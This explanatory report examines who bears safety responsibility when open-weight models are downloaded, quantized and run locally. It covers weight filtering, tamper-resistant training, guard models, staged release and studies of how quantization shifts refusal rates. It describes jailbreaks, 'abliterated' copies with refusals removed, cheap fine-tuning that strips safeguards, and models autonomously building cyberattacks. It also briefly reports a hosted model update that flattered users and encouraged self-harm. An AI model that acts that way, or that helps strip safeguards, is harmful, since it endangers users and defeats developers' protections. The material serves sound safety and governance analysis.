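# Who is responsible for safety when open-weight AI models run on people's own computers

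## How does a published model end up answering on someone's own computer?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the terms of its licence. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model can have several billion of them, and a computer that holds them can generate text without connecting to the organisation that trained the model. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" for that reason in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety and governance organisation, and the model developer Z.AI.

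Running these models at home became practical in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. Meta's original LLaMA models had depended on NVIDIA hardware, but llama.cpp was written to run them on a MacBook by storing each weight in about 4 bits. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits that release with starting the local-model movement. Some people run models locally because sensitive data has to stay on their premises, others because their internet connection is unreliable. Either way, they use the model without a company as intermediary, which attracts many users but also creates the safety problem.

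### Five roles and a user

The publisher trains a model and releases its weights. A quantizer then makes a smaller copy by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, and uploads it. Other people at this stage retrain, merge or edit the model before uploading it. A model hub, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, hosts the files for download. A local runtime is a program, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio, that loads a file and generates text on the user's machine. The application builder connects the runtime to an interface, data and tools, and the user asks the questions.

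One person or company often fills several of these roles. The llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company that runs the hub now also backs one of the main runtimes. Ollama makes a runtime and hosts its own library of packaged models. A user who wants a quantized copy that nobody has uploaded can make one with the tool described in llama.cpp's *quantize* guide, or on a Hugging Face page that needs no set-up. Anyone who connects a local model to their own files and email is also an application builder, though they may not think of themselves as one.

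Most users never work directly with a model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary users as people who rely on tools made by others, but note that this limits them less than one might expect. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result for anyone to download.

### One model, handover by handover

Granite 4.2 8B, a language model from IBM, has about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for published models, it takes up 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. The runtime has to hold all of that in memory, which would fill a typical laptop's memory. Storing the weights at 4.5 bits each reduces the requirement to about 4.5 GB.

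Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights. The tool divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and replaces every weight with a small whole number. The runtime multiplies that number by the scale to recover an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0523 becomes 5 and comes back as 0.05. Four bits allow sixteen whole numbers, but four-bit files average somewhat more than four bits per weight because the scales take up space and quantizers usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision. A quantizer can also run sample text through the model beforehand to estimate which weights matter most. The tool then uses these estimates, stored in a file called an importance matrix, to pick scales that keep the error on those weights low.

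llama.cpp's developers measured the savings on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of nearly the same size. At 16 bits the file came to about 16 GB, and their test machine generated 29 tokens (word fragments) a second. In a popular format called Q4_K_M, which works out at 4.89 bits per weight, the file shrank to 4.9 GB and the speed rose to 72 tokens a second. A slightly tighter format, at 4.46 bits, came to 4.5 GB. The rounding costs some accuracy, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

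A quantizer known as bartowski, one of the best known on Hugging Face, made the small copies of Granite. The repository page, *granite 4.2 8b GGUF*, links to IBM's original and names the llama.cpp release used to make the copies. That is more than most quantizers disclose, but it does not prove that the small file is a faithful copy of IBM's model. A publisher can sign its weights cryptographically, but the signature covers the full-size files, which most local users never load. If the quantizer signs the small file, that signature shows who made it but not what they did to it.

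Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the 200 most-downloaded repositories of this kind on Hugging Face in August 2026 each recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild its file bit for bit. None of the 198 that qualified did. This result is partly built into the test, since the file format has no standard field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the rounding, and it is not evidence of tampering. For Granite 4.2 3B, a smaller sibling that bartowski also quantized, the published description was enough to reproduce 263 of the 363 arrays of weights in the Q4_K_M file. All 363 matched once Liu and Tsai supplied the precision that bartowski had chosen for each array.

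The user then runs one command that names bartowski's repository and the Q4_K_M format, and llama.cpp downloads the file, loads it and starts a server at 127.0.0.1:8080, an address on the user's own computer. Ollama's command is equally short. One of the sample commands in Hugging Face's guide for Ollama users downloads an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. That command has the same form as the ones for ordinary models.

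The model arrives as a single GGUF file containing its weights and metadata. The specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, recommends but does not require standard fields for the licence, the parent model, the quantizer's name and the chat template, a text pattern explained below. The few required fields cover technical matters such as the model's architecture, so a GGUF file can be valid without naming a licence or parent model.

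In the last step, an application calls the runtime. The commands on bartowski's page connect Granite to OpenClaw, an agent program that lets a model use tools and take actions. The set-up command registers the local address as OpenClaw's default model and includes an option named "accept-risk". The local server takes requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service, so a builder can often move an application from a hosted model to a local one by changing little more than an address. Any filtering and logging the hosting company did then no longer happens, and the builder may not notice because the application still works.

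### Where a safety layer can sit

A safety layer is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action. One such layer is in the weights themselves. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them carefully, and its effects are spread through the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so every copy of the weights includes them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also affects the weights, and Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences. Their description of safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release is therefore slightly overstated, but they are right that the publisher can't be sure any safety layer outside the weights will be present when the model runs.

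The chat template and the system prompt are separate from the weights. A language model works on one continuous string of text, and the chat template turns a conversation into that string by adding markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, an explainer from a maker of local-model software, adds that templates also lay out tool descriptions, reasoning and images. A model that receives different markers from those used in its training usually performs worse without any error message, as a Hugging Face forum thread, *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, warns. The system prompt contains standing instructions placed before the user's messages, such as an instruction to send anyone who describes an emergency to the emergency services. A publisher can write a default system prompt into the template, but the application or the user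 can replace it with anything.

Templates sometimes change on the way. In another forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user who had noticed odd behaviour in many models investigated a quantized copy of Google's Gemma 4. The full template was still in bartowski's GGUF file, but the hub was passing Ollama a generic 159-byte replacement that made no provision for tools or reasoning. A reply blamed the hub's conversion between two template languages. That seems the most likely explanation, since the quantizer's file was intact and Ollama was using what it had received. The user was complaining about general behaviour, not refusals, but any safety instruction that a publisher puts in the template takes the same route. When somebody imports a model into Ollama with no template at all, the default sends the user's words to the model verbatim, and Ollama's documentation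 says that this leaves correct formatting to the user.

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and can block them. IBM publishes a family of guard models called Granite Guardian, which check whether a model's input and output meet set criteria and look for attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards. No standard GGUF field tells a runtime to fetch a guard model, and the commands that connect Granite to OpenClaw start only Granite. Someone who wants the protection has to find and download Guardian separately, run it as well, and write or configure the software that sends it each message. Anyone who controls the machine can also turn it off.

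The application sets the model's permissions. Dries Buytaert, the programmer who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). The model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the tools and permissions the agent provides and on the access that the computer, the network and the database allow. The agent's builder also decides whether a person must approve the action first and whether anyone can undo it. These controls do not depend on the model refusing, so they work even when its own safeguards have failed. They do not prevent harmful text, because text can appear on the screen without any of these permissions.

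The remaining layer is monitoring by a service operator, who can watch for patterns of abuse, limit or close accounts, and change the model when something goes wrong. A model running on someone's own computer, at the local address 127.0.0.1, has no service operator to do this.

### The same layers in a hosted service

When somebody uses a company's own chat service, that company controls all of these layers. It trained the model and keeps the weights private. It also writes the system prompt, runs any filters, decides what the assistant may do and keeps the logs. If another firm builds an application on the company's programming interface, that firm sets the permissions and writes part of the system prompt, but the company still runs the model and can cut off access.

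Hosted safeguards fail too. Users talk hosted models out of refusing, and customers have overridden safety training through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. But the provider of a hosted model can act afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it could not reach the copies on other people's machines. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) observes that concentrating control in one company also has a drawback, since outsiders see less of what that company does.

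A cloud company can also download an open-weight model and offer it as a service, and it can then monitor its use in much the same ways as any other operator. So the lack of oversight comes from where the model runs as well as from the openness of its weights.

The table follows each layer through the handovers on the local route.

| Safety layer | Publisher to quantizer | Quantizer to runtime, through the hub | Runtime to application |
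|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Travels with the file, though rounding alters the weights | Travels with the file | Travels: it affects every answer |
| Chat template | Travels only if the quantizer copies it into the GGUF | Travels with the file, unless the hub or runtime substitutes another | Travels only if the application uses the runtime's chat interface |
| System prompt | Travels only if someone copies it | Travels only if someone copies it, into the template or a separate file | Travels only if the application keeps it |
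| Guard model | Travels only if someone copies it, as a separate model | Travels only if the user downloads it as well | Travels only if the application calls it |
| Application permissions | Cannot travel | Cannot travel | Cannot travel: the builder sets them anew |
| Monitoring by a service operator | Cannot travel | Cannot travel | Cannot travel, though a builder can keep local logs |

A safety layer distributed with the model file can still be removed. Anyone with the weights can retrain them, and anyone with the GGUF file can edit its chat template.

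### Able to, obliged to, and doing it

Asking who is responsible for a harm can mean asking who was able to prevent it, who had a legal duty to prevent it, or who in practice does anything about it. These are often different people. Hugging Face can take down bartowski's repository, but that doesn't establish whether the law requires it to in a given case or how often it removes such files. IBM could shape Granite's weights until release, but since then it has been unable to change the copy on the laptop, whatever the law might require.

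*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a "responsibility mismatch" between hubs, the software frameworks that load models, and the people who use them. All three could do more, but each can point to a safeguard that another offers. Hugging Face's documentation recommends that developers use trusted sources, review the code in a repository and fix each download to one exact version, but nothing enforces this advice. The frameworks have security controls, but many are optional, and application code then loads models without adding its own checks.

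Interviews with engineers suggest that this comes from how they see their work as well as from a gap in the tools. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises work by Widder and Nafus, who found that AI engineers described their work as one module in a chain. People in that position tend to accept responsibility for the component they directly control and can overlook harms that arise elsewhere.

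Buytaert proposes closing the gap by matching each party's responsibility to its abilities. Publishers would answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Control alone may also be an inadequate basis for assigning a duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes also weighing each actor's contribution and knowledge, because suppliers often do not pass on what they know about risks, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers are combined. The Granite set-up has this problem in a mild form. IBM knows how it trained the model but cannot see the laptop. The person at the laptop controls nearly everything, from the choice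 of file to what OpenClaw may access, but may never have heard of a chat template.

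## Which safeguards can a publisher build in that survive the download?

Once a publisher releases a model's weights, any protection it wants on users' computers must already be in the file or depend on someone else installing it. The options differ mainly in how much work it takes to undo them. The most durable is to keep the model from learning something dangerous in the first place.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

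Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A publisher can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before that stage begins. Anyone who later wants to add that knowledge has to find suitable text and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents on biology relevant to weapons. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged fewer than 10% of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, but for most of the training the team skipped this step and discarded every flagged document. That removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering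 took less than 1% of the computing that training needed.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first had to remove some questions, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see the answer options side by side. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

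The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The training used 305 million tokens of scientific text on the excluded subjects and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as defences added after pretraining did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

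It is uncertain how far this carries over to the models people download, because the test models were small and had no training as chat assistants. OpenAI also got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology performance.

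The two results are compatible, because half of a large collection probably still covers most of the subjects in it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that the results may depend on how the publisher does it. They add that publishers seldom disclose how much they filtered, which makes comparison difficult.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive or comply with a bad request without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a few documents that a filter can catch.

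### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the model's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Moonshot wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

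*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model failed twice as often as the version without the cuts, but the cuts removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3.

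Timing may explain part of this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining would remain in the new model. Moonshot's figures compare the two versions as the company trained them, so they do not measure how much of the difference would survive fine-tuning by others.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing open weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability further. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above an existing open model to below it. One publisher's restraint does limited good while others release without it, because an attacker can still download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model.

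### Information supplied at run time, and the argument from cost

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. On a home computer, an agent with a search tool could fetch such text without the user having to look for it.

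O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person whose search tool can find the text could also find it without the model. That is a fair point about a single document, but a model may also help by choosing and combining sources. Casper and colleagues think a model that lacks knowledge of a field might do this badly, as people do outside their own subject, but they know of no direct test on large models.

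The main argument for partial measures is that they make attacks more expensive. Computing is a small part of the expense. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands, which Casper and colleagues note may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training text is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They also say nobody yet understands well how the effort spent collecting such material relates to the damage it can do.

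This argument applies best to individuals working alone. An organisation could afford to retrain the model, and would only have to pay once, because it could upload the result for everyone else. If the information is supplied at run time instead, each user needs access to it.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Safety training, unlike filtering, leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove this training and use the model's full ability. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

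The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. This is partly a comparison between two ways of releasing a model, because a hosted model can have filters around it that a downloaded one lacks.

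*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures. In 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit 50 times. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release five months earlier, did so 56 times. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero.

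An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 was further behind a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Earlier evidence also suggested that open models were less dangerous than people feared. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July evaluation of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks of a benchmark called ExploitBench. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

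K3's safeguards had little to do with that result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards did not block the work and that the model lacked the skill. GLM-5.3 has more of that skill, and Anthropic's results make the July evaluation a poor guide to what open models can do now.

Z.AI had some control over how well GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A publisher that filters its pretraining data therefore also has to decide what to train the model to do afterwards.

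### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing and harmless ones don't. Other methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to withstand them.

Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that the best methods last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other teams attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

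In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly failed under fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, so a developer who adapts a model for an honest purpose could disable it without noticing. Adding circuit breaking to filtering still helped models resist some attacks, and it stopped them from using the biology abstracts in their prompts. That protection also failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning.

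The same team also trained models on false biology, hoping this would be harder to reverse than a lack of knowledge. It brought no clear benefit and often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers. Tse and colleagues describe another idea, which is to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining and leave those modules out of the release. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

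### Marks that identify a model

A watermark can help investigators identify a model or establish whether a model wrote a particular text, but it cannot prevent misuse. Some watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, and a local user can switch those off. To include a watermark in the downloaded file itself, a publisher has to put it in the weights, for example by training in an unusual behaviour that only the publisher knows how to trigger, or by adding a faint pattern of noise to the parameters.

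Casper and colleagues report that current marks for tracing a model's output can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing part of the network). Most people who run models at home use quantized copies, so a mark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Some marks that identify the model itself are more durable but are still vulnerable to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

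Even without a mark, investigators can compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Tracing models merged from several parents is still an unsolved problem. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat both marks and ancestry tests with some effort, but argue that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

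### Guard models and recommended system prompts

Like IBM, Alibaba and NVIDIA offer guard models, called Qwen3Guard and NemoGuard. The main model only turns input text into output text, so it cannot call its guard, and somebody else has to install and connect the guard. A recommended system prompt takes less work, but it also depends on the application to include it.

A publisher can make both easy to adopt by providing clear instructions and working sample code, but it cannot make anyone use them. Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing guard models because they help prevent accidental harm, deter unsophisticated attackers and give application builders a starting point. This makes them useful for ordinary users who aren't trying to get round the safeguards.

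### Testing the worst case before release

Since other people can strip a model's safeguards, a publisher has to consider what the model could do without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 challenges from security competitions. OpenAI kept these versions private.

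The researchers compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. It scored below o3 in hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the danger from existing open models.

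Some gaps in this work made gpt-oss look worse than it was next to rival open models. The team did not put those models through the same hostile training, so they may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested. Other gaps made gpt-oss look safer than it was. For example, the team did not try training it on the documents that had been filtered out, and accepts that doing so might have raised its biology results further.

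A more basic problem with the comparison to existing models, which Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge, is that small increases in danger from each release can add up to a large one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured itself against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

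Few publishers report as much as OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025, taking one from each organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in some cases in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported tests of tampering with the model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or marks in the weights. Some publishers may have done these things without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell.

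### Holding back the weights

Restricting the release of the weights is a safeguard, and the only one that users cannot remove while the restriction is in place. A publisher can withhold the weights altogether, or give a few groups access first and see what they find. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for considering a model too dangerous should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the publisher cannot add controls later. They recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a set danger threshold and staging the release of models that fall just short of it.

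Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the cyber risk. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then widened access through its own service. It published the weights on 25 August, which was three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze.

Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release and say that the weights came out only after safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Fasano and colleagues describe the same model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Both accounts can be right, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but does not change the weights themselves.

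Eleven days is a short time for that. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, more than three weeks after the weights came out. The findings could still help people defend their systems, but they came too late to affect the release.

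Delay also hurts defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems, and Moonshot says the same of open weights in general. Small organisations that are not among the selected partners have to wait for that help. Özcan and colleagues suggest a tiered system that sets stricter conditions for stronger models and might release some weights only to verified users. So far, publishers largely make these decisions on their own judgement.

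### What remains possible afterwards

A publisher cannot recall a downloaded model because the copy works without the publisher's involvement. It does not expire, and users can load it without anyone's permission. Deleting the original from a hub leaves every existing copy in place, including quantized ones that other people have uploaded under their own names.

The publisher can release a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues point out that this helps only if developers choose to adopt it. For a typical local user, a quantizer has to convert the new version first, and the user then has to hear about it and download it. Users who prefer the old version can keep it. Warnings are also hard to deliver, because the publisher usually doesn't know who is running the model.

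Publishers can still look for signs of trouble. Tse and colleagues suggest checking the altered copies that people post publicly, sharing incident reports with other companies and watching for abuse of similar hosted models. None of this reveals what happens on a private computer, but it may show a publisher what to change before its next release.

A publisher can also ask a hub to take down a dangerous derivative. Removal makes the derivative harder to find, although anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere. The publisher also needs grounds for the request. GLM-5.3 came with terms close to the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify a work, so Z.AI would probably have to rely on the hub's own rules.

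## What changes when someone else compresses or modifies the model?

A derivative is any model made from another by quantizing, retraining, merging or editing it, so the small copies that most people run at home are derivatives. Many people who make derivatives only want a smaller file that behaves like the original. Others retrain a model for a new use and weaken its safeguards without noticing, and some remove the safeguards deliberately.

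### Who makes the copies

Publishers make some of the small copies themselves. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, uploads its own GGUF files of Qwen3-8B. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how much quantized models differ from their originals, used files from the uploaders bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory for models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, also publishes quantized copies of other firms' models, and Ollama offers such copies in its own library.

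A large share of downloads now goes through these intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, one repackaging account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. With two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, its share was more than 22%. Users with no listed affiliation had another 33.8%, though many of them make image models or train new variants instead of compressing existing ones. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

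These figures show roughly where people get their files, but not how many people use them. They leave out Ollama's library, so they probably understate how many local users depend on someone else's copy. Fairly few makers produce the most popular files. The 198 GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 accounts.

### What quantization does to refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in as many as eight compressed formats. It compared each copy's refusals of harmful requests with those of the full-precision model, or of the most precise copy available.

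| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals, in percentage points | Copies Kadadekar rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

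The AWQ and GPTQ methods use sample text to choose the rounded values. In seven of the 11 copies made with these methods, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. (The table shows smaller maximums because it uses a judge model's verdicts.) A maker who checked only the quality of ordinary answers could have approved all seven.

Rounding can also make a model refuse more, though in one test it made a model comply more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and checked whether the model carried on. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests and its 4-bit copy for 24.2%. When Kaya read a sample of the replies,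 the increase was larger, at 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

Compression did not change Llama 3.2 3B's results in that test, but it did change how often the model complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of 400 such prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

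Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by replacing the rounding errors with random ones of equal size. The six random versions of each model showed almost no change on average, although individual versions of Llama moved by as much as 7 points. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on how a particular tool rounds a particular model and cannot be predicted from the number of bits alone.

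Q4_K_M, the popular format used in the Granite example, did better. It changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests and had no significant effect on the two models Kaya tried it on. But Kaya made those files without an importance matrix, and bartowski uses one, so Kaya's result does not directly cover some of the most popular copies.

### Where the studies conflict

Kadadekar and Kaya report conflicting results for compressed copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, but the GPTQ copy improved, complying with jailbreaks about 5 percentage points less often.

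The prompts may be part of the explanation, because Kadadekar mostly asked for harmful material directly. The files also differed. Kaya points out that every copy has its own rounding errors, so two audits of the same model can disagree. That seems plausible, but neither researcher tested the other's files. Scoring also matters a great deal. Kadadekar counted refusals in two ways, and the results for one Mistral 7B file differed by 65 points.

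Earlier work does not settle how compression affects safety. Kaya cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized models that found no quantization method was consistently the safest, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises older evidence that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's refusal of harmful requests.

There is less disagreement about very low precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a related setting, the precision of the cache where a runtime stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful prompts at full precision and 65.0% with a 4-bit cache. Its refusal rate rose to 76.6% with a 3-bit cache but dropped to 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate barely changed down to 3 bits, then fell from 71.6% to 13.4% at 2 bits. The weights were the same throughout, so even careful tests of a model file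 may not show how it behaves under another user's settings.

### Copies that are faithful but do not work

Some model files lose most of their usefulness when compressed to the lowest precisions. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks. Seven failed almost completely, with six solving none of the tasks and one solving six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They still produced text at normal speed.

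Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights with the same recipe, and the results matched Ollama's files exactly, so nobody had corrupted or tampered with those files. The recipe was unsuitable because it left out an importance matrix. At three levels of precision, adding one to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

Milder damage is harder to spot. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) warns that models of up to about 2 billion parameters can lose the meanings of rare words when compressed below 4 bits, while still writing fluently. In that study, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M was stable for every model of at least 1 billion parameters except Unsloth's copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 5%.

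### Why tests of the original do not certify the copy

A safety test records how one set of weights responded to one set of prompts. Compressing a model by quantization changes its weights, and even small changes can affect whether the model refuses a request, because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. If one of those words changes, the rest of the reply can change with it.

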